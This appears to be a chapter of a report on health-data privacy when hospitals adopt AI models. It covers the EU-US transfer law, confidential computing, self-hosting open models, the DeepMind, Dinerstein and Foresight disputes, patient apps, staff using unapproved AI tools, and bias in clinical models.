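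In September 2025 the EU's General Court dismissed a challenge to the EU-US Data Privacy Framework by Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament. The court judged the framework on the facts of July 2023, so it did not consider later events, including the Trump administration's removal of three members of the American board that oversees surveillance programs. Those removals, in January 2025, left the board without a quorum. Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice in October 2025. The framework remains valid unless that court annuls it or the Commission withdraws it. The Court of Justice annulled both of the framework's predecessors, in 2015 and 2020.

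The Irish hospital should therefore check the state of the appeal and put the standard clauses in its contract as a fallback. But assessments under the clauses usually rely on the same American safeguards as the framework, so a judgment against those safeguards would weaken both.

### Why European servers may not be enough

Vendors often answer these concerns by offering to host the data in Europe. This removes some transfers but may leave others. For example, OpenAI can store and process prompts in Europe, but this excludes "system data" such as account details and usage statistics. Those are personal data about the doctors, even if they contain nothing about patients.

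The CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities with a valid order demand data that a provider under US jurisdiction controls, even if the servers are abroad. In June 2025 a senior lawyer at Microsoft France told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that French data would never reach American authorities without French approval. He added that this had not happened.

Such a demand is very unlikely for most patients. The Irish hospital must still consider the risk, because Article 28 allows a controller to use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees. The hospital can ask how the vendor would contest an order, and choose a setting that stores no prompts, since the vendor can't hand over notes it no longer has.

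Vendors may also have to keep data they had promised to delete. OpenAI removes API prompts from its logs after 30 days "unless we are legally required to retain them". In a copyright case brought by the *New York Times*, an American court ordered it in 2025 to preserve data it would otherwise have deleted. The order did not affect customers with zero retention.

### Confidential computing

*Confidential computing* uses hardware to hide data from the people who run a server. It could let the vendor's model summarise notes that neither the vendor nor its cloud company can read. It works in five steps:

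1. The server's processor sets up a protected area of memory, called a *trusted execution environment*. It encrypts everything in this area with a key that stays inside the chip. A suitable graphics processor blocks outside access to its own memory, and the two chips encrypt the data they exchange.
2. When the software loads, the processor calculates a short fingerprint of it. Changing one line of the program would change the fingerprint.
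3. The processor puts the fingerprint in a report and signs it with a key that only a genuine chip should have. This proof of what is running is called *attestation*.
4. Larkfield's computer checks the signature, the chip's security updates and the fingerprint. If they match what Larkfield has approved, it releases the key that decrypts the notes, in a form that only the protected area can open.
5. The program decrypts the notes, produces the summary and encrypts it before sending it back.

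Confidential computing usually slows a model only modestly. Jianwei Zhu and colleagues tested language models on NVIDIA's H100 graphics processor in 2024 and found an overhead below 7% for most typical requests, and almost none for large models with long inputs. Most of the delay came from moving data between the chips. Marcin Chrapek and colleagues found a loss of 4% to 8% in 2025. The loss can be far greater if a model is too big for the graphics processor's memory and parts of it have to be moved in and out repeatedly. Yifan Tan and colleagues saw output fall by more than half in that situation. NVIDIA says its newer Blackwell processors run at nearly full speed with confidential computing turned on.

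Attestation would show Larkfield which program is running, but not whether the program is safe. If the approved software copies notes to an outside log, the attestation report will still match. Someone Larkfield trusts must therefore inspect the code, and again whenever the vendor updates it. Dhiman also notes that users must trust the chip's manufacturer, and that *side channels*, which are clues such as timing, can leak information about protected data.

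An attacker with physical access to the server is a greater problem. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the firm Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. Using a device that cost less than $1,000 to build, they read traffic between a server's processor and its memory and extracted signing keys from Intel and AMD systems. An attacker with such a key could forge the proof in step 3. The hospital therefore still depends on the cloud company to control physical access to the servers.

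Confidential computing doesn't change the vendor's role under HIPAA. ZwillGen's *HIPAA and the Cloud* (2016) reports HHS's position that a cloud company holding encrypted PHI is a business associate even without the key, an arrangement HHS calls a "no-view" service. Healthcare Innovation's *OCR Offers Guidance on HIPAA and Cloud Computing* quotes HHS as saying that such a company "is not exempt from any otherwise applicable requirements", although HHS applies them flexibly. A vendor avoids the role only if all the data it receives is de-identified, according to HHS's *If a CSP receives and maintains only information that has been de-identified*.

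The vendor would also remain a processor for the Irish hospital. The effect on transfers is less certain. In 2021 the European Data Protection Board accepted encryption as protection against foreign authorities if the key stayed in Europe, but it could see no effective technical measure for a cloud service that needs readable data. Its recommendations came before graphics processors offered confidential computing. The hospital could reasonably cite the technology in its assessment, but a regulator might not find it sufficient.

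### Running an open model in the hospital

Larkfield could avoid the vendor by running an *open-weight* model, which anyone can download. If it ran the model on its own server, no other company would need to see the notes. The hospital would need no business associate agreement for the model, Irish notes could stay in Ireland, and the hospital would decide how long to keep prompts. If it rented a server instead, the company providing the server would be a business associate or processor.

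Whether a hospital can afford to host its own model depends mainly on volume. Suppose each request contains 20,000 tokens of notes and produces a 500-token summary. At invented prices of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, each summary costs 6.75 cents. At 400 summaries a day, Larkfield would pay the vendor about $9,900 a year. Running its own model might cost $150,000 a year: $50,000 for two servers, spread over their lifetime, $15,000 for power and support, and $85,000 for half an engineer's time. On these figures, self-hosting is cheaper only above about 6,100 summaries a day. A large hospital group that uses language models for many tasks could reach that volume, and those tasks could share one server.

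The hospital's staff would also have to take over the vendor's security work, including installing updates, controlling who can send requests, watching the logs and keeping a spare server ready. This work is easy to do badly. In September 2025 researchers at Cisco found that anyone on the internet could reach more than 1,100 servers running Ollama, a popular program for open models. Larkfield should download models from a source it can verify, in a file format that can't run hidden code, and block the server's outgoing connections. A large vendor employs far more security specialists than a hospital can, though it is also a more attractive target for attackers.

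The choice between an open model and the vendor's hosted one may depend on the quality of their summaries. A smaller open model could omit a penicillin allergy that a better hosted model would include, and that omission could harm a patient more than encrypted storage for 30 days would. Larkfield should test both on the same few hundred notes, running the open model inside the hospital and the vendor's under a signed agreement. Clinicians should then count the serious errors without knowing which model wrote each summary. If the open model does about as well, the Irish hospital has good reason to use it, because it would avoid the transfer problem. The Ohio hospital has less to gain and might reasonably stay with the vendor.

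## Cases where technical controls were not enough

In three well-known disputes over patient data, patients, doctors and campaigners objected to the decision to share or use the data in the first place. Nobody broke into a system, and no court or regulator found that a record had leaked. The organisations involved also had serious arguments in their defence.

### The Royal Free and DeepMind

In September 2015 the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, agreed to share patient records with DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google. DeepMind was building Streams, a phone app that alerts doctors when blood tests suggest acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. The app used a fixed formula from the National Health Service (NHS), not machine learning. To test it, the trust sent DeepMind identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients, some going back five years.

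DeepMind held the records as the trust's processor. It encrypted them and kept them apart from Google's own data. It had no permission to use them for AI research. The trust had not told its patients, who learned of the scale of the sharing from *New Scientist* in 2016. The trust argued that patients had implicitly consented because the app was part of their direct care.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, rejected that argument in July 2017. It found that testing an app was not care and that patients would not have expected their records to be used for it. It was not persuaded that the trust needed 1.6 million records for a safety test, and it thought the contract with DeepMind was too weak. The ICO did not fine the trust, but made it promise to establish a proper legal basis, assess the privacy risks and commission an audit. The ICO ruled against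 only the trust because it was the controller, although The Verge blamed both parties in its headline, *Google’s DeepMind and UK hospitals made illegal deal for health data*.

The trust had reasons for sending so much data. Almost any inpatient can develop kidney injury, so it could not tell in advance whose results the app would need. Invented records, like OpenSAFELY's dummy patients, would also have lacked the errors in real records that make alerts fail. The app seems to have helped. In 2019 Alistair Connell and colleagues, some of whom DeepMind employed or paid, reported that staff missed 3.3% of emergency kidney-injury cases, down from 12.4%, although patients' kidneys did not recover measurably more often. The ICO said the same year that it had no outstanding concerns about how the trust was then using Streams.

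These arguments are stronger for the live app than for the test. A hospital can test most of an alert system on a few thousand records, and it can tell its patients first. Better isolation would not have changed the ICO's main findings, because they concerned what the data was used for, how much was used and how openly.

A former patient, Andrew Prismall, then sued Google and DeepMind for misuse of private information, on behalf of everyone whose records the trust had sent. English law allows such a *representative action* only if all the members have the same interest, so the court could consider only facts true of all of them. Some patients' records contained almost nothing sensitive, and some patients had talked publicly about their treatment. The High Court stopped the claim in 2023, and the Court of Appeal agreed in December 2024, because not every member could show a reasonable expectation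 of privacy. Neither court decided whether the transfer had been lawful. The ruling makes it hard for patients to sue together over a very large dataset, because a larger group has fewer facts in common.

### *Dinerstein v Google*

The University of Chicago's hospital gave Google records of adult inpatients from 2009 to 2016 for research on predicting deaths, readmissions and long stays. The hospital removed names and other direct identifiers but kept the dates of service. It also included doctors' free-text notes, with identifiers removed. Google stored the records in an encrypted, access-controlled and audited system, and its contract with the university forbade Google to identify anyone.

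Matt Dinerstein, who had stayed in the hospital twice in 2015, sued the university and Google in 2019. He argued that Google could identify patients by matching the dates in their records with location data from their phones. He also argued that the hospital had broken a promise not to sell his records, because Google had given the university a permanent licence to use the resulting models.

The project's defenders could point out that HIPAA allows dates in a limited data set. Nobody presented evidence that Google had tried to identify a patient. The research also produced results that other scientists could examine. In 2018 Alvin Rajkomar and colleagues published models trained on 216,221 hospital stays at Chicago and a second centre. The models predicted death in hospital with an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.94.

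A federal judge dismissed the case in 2020. She thought Dinerstein had plausibly alleged that the licence was payment for his records but had not shown that he lost any money. In July 2023 the Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal for a different reason. It held that he had no *standing*, the right to bring a case in federal court, because he had alleged no actual harm and no imminent risk of it. Google had promised not to identify him, and he did not claim that it had taken any step to do so.

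The appeal court therefore never ruled on whether the hospital had followed HIPAA. Patients can't sue under HIPAA, so they have to sue under contract or privacy law instead, and few can prove a loss from an identification that might never happen.

Better technical controls would have helped more here than in London. The university could have shifted each patient's dates by a random number of days, which keeps the intervals a model needs, or let Google's researchers work on the university's own servers. Either measure would have addressed most of the concern about phone locations, but not the complaint about the licence, because a patient who objects to a company profiting from her records would object wherever the server is.

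### Foresight

Of the three projects, Foresight had the strictest technical controls. Researchers at University College London and King's College London trained it to predict the next event in a person's medical history, as a language model predicts the next word. *NHS England pauses AI project fed health data of 57m patients* (Ball, 2025) reports that they built it on Llama 2, Meta's open model. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* describes the training data as more than 10 billion events, such as admissions, diagnoses and prescriptions, from about 57 million people between November 2018 and December 2023.

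Researchers on an AI project to predict health outcomes worked inside NHS England's secure research environment, and neither the data nor the trained model could leave it. Amazon and Databricks supplied the computing power but could not open the data, the model or its outputs. NHS staff had to check any result before it left, NHS England told Digital Health News (*AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern*, 2025).

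Some of the records came from general practitioners (GPs), who had supplied them for Covid-19 research. *Data sovereignty and stewardship* (Ali, 2026) explains that each GP practice is the legal controller of its own patients' records, so GPs answer for what happens to them. In May 2025 the researchers announced the model to the press. The joint IT committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners said nobody had told it that these records were being used to train an AI model. The college's chair wanted to be sure that the data were not "being used beyond its scope" (RCGP, 2025). The committee asked NHS England to pause the project and refer itself to the ICO. NHS England paused it on 29 May.

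The privacy campaign group medConfidential complained to the ICO in July. Its *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025) argued that the records were still personal data. NHS England had replaced names, addresses, birth dates and NHS numbers with a code but left the other fields untouched. A woman who has given birth three times almost certainly has a unique set of delivery dates, and anyone who knows them could find the rest of her history. medConfidential is right about the law, but its argument is weaker on actual risk, because only approved researchers could see the records.

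Most of the dispute was about who had approved the project. In *Medical Records*, the health minister Merron (2025) told Parliament that Foresight was one of 71 projects under a single agreement on heart disease and Covid-19. Independent advisers had reviewed that agreement repeatedly between June 2020 and November 2022 but had not reviewed the individual projects, which an oversight board approved. In an earlier answer, *NHS*, Merron (2025) said that NHS England had a representative on the board and that no project could go ahead without that person's approval.

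So the researchers had followed the process in the agreement, and NHS England had agreed to the project. But according to medConfidential, Foresight began in 2023, after the last independent review on the minister's list. If so, the independent advisers who approved the sharing of records for Covid research never considered whether that sharing should extend to training a generative model on the records of nearly the whole population.

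The project's purpose is also debatable. Its official title refers to patients' histories "across the COVID-19 pandemic", and the researchers had good reason to study the pandemic's long-term effects. But NHS England's case study lists extending the model beyond Covid-related research among the team's aims. Purpose limitation is meant to prevent researchers from training a general model under a Covid permission and looking for wider uses later.

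The researchers hoped for large benefits. *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs*, from the NIHR Biomedical Research Centre at UCLH, says the model could identify when early treatment would save lives. The British Heart Foundation expected it to help prevent heart attacks and strokes. A model trained on everyone's data can also learn about rare diseases and small ethnic groups, which smaller datasets often miss.

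There is a wider argument for making approval quicker. Cathie Sudlow, a former chief scientist of the research body that coordinated access to the data, said in April 2026 in evidence to the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Innovation in the NHS* (2026) that 75% or more of the public generally support wider use of health data. She also said that researchers may wait months or years for access, and that one refusal in a long chain of decision-makers can end a study. Patients do lose something when research is delayed, but general support for research in a survey doesn't show that people who gave data for one emergency would agree to a different use. In this case, skipping the independent review has delayed the researchers far longer than the review would have.

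The ICO does not appear to have published a decision on Foresight. Its *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025) records that it withheld part of its correspondence with NHS England about the project when someone requested it. The only account of the ICO's findings is the complainant's, in medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study*, a hostile blog post. According to the post, the ICO found that NHS England was the controller and accepted NHS England's view that Foresight was a Covid project, but the post also mentions findings that the team had broken NHS England's rules.

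Foresight was still on hold in late 2026. The researchers published a preprint in August. According to the passage medConfidential quotes, they had trained several versions of the model and measured their performance before the pause, but had not yet asked to take any results out. medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026, online by mid-November) says nobody has submitted the project for approval. Outsiders therefore still can't tell whether the model works, more than a year and a half after the announcement.

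The data had stayed where they were supposed to be, so stronger isolation would not have helped, but sending the GPs' representatives a one-page summary before training began might have helped a great deal. Larkfield could require such a summary for any project that reuses records collected for another purpose, and ask the advisers specifically about the new use.

### When a patient moves her record to an app

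Patients can also take data out of the hospital's control. The Ohio pneumonia patient may ask the hospital to send her records to an app on her phone, and the November 2026 Privacy Rule expressly recognises this route. The hospital generally can't cite the app's privacy policy as a reason to refuse, though it may warn her. HHS does not hold the hospital responsible for what the app's company does with the copy.

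HIPAA stops applying to that copy because the company works for the patient and not for the hospital:

| | Her chart at the hospital | The copy in her app |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | HIPAA's list of purposes | Whatever the company's terms allow, within consumer and state law |
| Advertising | Needs her written authorisation, with narrow exceptions | Depends on the terms, her consent and the state |
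| Security | The Security Rule | No detailed federal rule, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unreasonable practices |
| Breach notice | Within 60 days, under HIPAA | Usually within 60 days, under the FTC's rule |
| Access and correction | Rights under HIPAA | Rights in some states only |

The same applies if she pastes her discharge letter into a general chatbot. ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, also lets users connect their medical records. If the Ohio hospital offered the same model to patients through its own website, OpenAI would be its business associate and HIPAA would apply, so a patient asking the same question would have different rights there, even if the two interfaces looked nearly identical.

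The FTC can act against health apps for unfair or deceptive practices. It also enforces the Health Breach Notification Rule, which it extended in 2024 to cover most health apps explicitly. Under that rule, a breach includes a company's own unauthorised sharing of data as well as theft by a hacker. In 2023 the drug-discount company GoodRx agreed to pay $1.5 million after the FTC accused it of passing details of users' medicines to Facebook, Google and others for advertising.

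These FTC powers work best against companies that break their promises. If an app openly asks to share data with advertisers and the user agrees, the FTC has much weaker grounds to object. Some states have stricter laws. Washington's My Health My Data Act, most of which took effect in 2024, requires consent to collect or share health data beyond what the service needs and a separate signed authorisation to sell the data. It also lets people sue. The Act would not cover most Ohio patients.

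An Irish patient who uses an app keeps more protection than an American patient, because the GDPR also applies to the app's company, which would normally need her explicit consent to process her health data. A hospital in either country can help by telling patients, when they connect an app, that the hospital's privacy promises don't cover the app's copy of their data.

### Staff who use unapproved tools

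A junior doctor might paste a patient's notes into a chatbot on her own account to draft a discharge letter. At a US hospital, this would be a presumed breach under HIPAA if the hospital had no business associate agreement covering her account. At an Irish hospital, it would probably also be a personal data breach under GDPR.

Health-care workers commonly use AI tools their employers have not approved. Wolters Kluwer, which sells clinical software, surveyed just over 500 American health-care workers and administrators in December 2025. More than 40% knew of colleagues who used unapproved AI tools, and nearly 20% had used one themselves. The second figure could well be too low, since people may be reluctant to admit it. Netskope, a security company that monitors its customers' network traffic, reported in 2025 that 71% of health-care workers who used generative AI at work did so through personal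 accounts, down from 87% a year earlier. Both companies sell products that address the problem, but they measured it in different ways and both found it to be widespread.

IBM's 2025 study of 600 organisations in many industries that had suffered a data breach found that unapproved AI tools contributed to one breach in five. Breaches cost about $670,000 more on average at organisations that used these tools heavily than at those that used them little or not at all. The tools may not explain the whole difference, because organisations that let staff use any tool they like may also be careless in other ways.

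A doctor left an Ontario hospital in 2023, but his personal email address stayed on the invitation to a regular meeting about liver patients. In September 2024 he installed an AI note-taker on his own device. The software found the meeting in his calendar, joined it without him, recorded the discussion of seven patients and emailed a summary to all 65 people on the invitation, 12 of whom no longer worked at the hospital. The hospital's record system worked properly throughout, but its access roles could not prevent the disclosure because the software recorded what people said in the meeting.

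Larkfield can block known chatbots on its own network, but staff can still use them on their phones. In the Wolters Kluwer survey, the most common reason staff gave for using unapproved tools was that they made work faster, so an approved tool will not replace them if it is slow or hard to reach. The doctor on the night shift needs one that opens inside the chart in a couple of seconds. Larkfield should also make it safe for her to report a mistake the next morning, because it is unlikely to find the breach otherwise.

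### A private model can still be wrong

A hospital can meet every duty in HIPAA and the GDPR and still use a model that harms patients. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues reported problems unrelated to privacy in a widely used sepsis model from Epic, an American supplier of record systems. They tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. At the alert setting they studied, it missed 67% of the stays in which sepsis developed, yet raised alerts on 18% of all stays. Epic disputed the methods and later released a new version that hospitals can train on their own patients' data.

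Leaving out sensitive data does not make a model fair. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied a commercial program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The program did not use race. It predicted each patient's future costs, and because less money was spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same illnesses, it ranked Black patients as healthier than they were. Correcting this would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers could discover the problem only because the hospital they studied had recorded its patients' race.

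Medical-device law in the US and the EU already covers the safety of models such as sepsis alerts. The EU's medical-device regulation has applied since May 2021. The EU AI Act also covers these models, but its main duties for AI in medical devices apply only from 2 August 2028, after EU legislators agreed in 2026 to postpone them by a year. HIPAA and the GDPR do not set accuracy requirements for sepsis alerts.

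Strict data minimisation can therefore get in the way of safety. Suppose Larkfield's Ohio model is tested on 500 patients with sepsis:

| Patients | Cases of sepsis | Detected | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 450 | 369 | 82% |
| Black | 50 | 31 | 62% |
| All | 500 | 400 | 80% |

If Larkfield had deleted ethnicity from every copy of the data, the team would see only the bottom row and conclude that the model worked well. Even with ethnicity, the team has only 50 cases for Black patients, so the true rate for them could plausibly be anywhere from about 49% to 75%. The team can be fairly confident that there is a gap, but not how large it is. Halving the width of that range would take four times as many cases, perhaps from several more years of records. A privacy officer would see a request for more patients, more years and a more sensitive field.

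Controlled access can solve much of this problem. Larkfield already leaves ethnicity out of the live model, and it can hold the field in a separate table, linked to the scores by a random code. For the audit, someone who does not build models can then join the two inside a secure environment, calculate the detection rate for each group and take out only those rates. The AI Act supports this approach by letting developers of high-risk systems process specially protected data to detect and correct bias, under strict safeguards, if other data would not be enough. Researchers already do similar work. The projects listed in Merron's answer include one on bias in ethnicity data and another on bias in clinical risk models, both under the same agreement as Foresight.

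The audit's reliability depends on the ethnicity data, which hospitals often record badly or not at all. medConfidential points out that Foresight's preprint does not list the improved ethnicity dataset that NHS England compiled during the pandemic, although one of the project's stated aims was to represent the whole population. If the team did not use that dataset, its checks on smaller groups may be less reliable.

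Very small groups remain a problem even with good records. If only six Traveller patients at the Irish hospital had sepsis last year, an output rule that hides counts of seven or fewer would suppress their results, but publishing those results could identify the patients in a small town. Larkfield can let the auditor show the six cases, inside the environment, to the clinicians responsible for the model's safety, and publish a combined figure once it has several years of cases.
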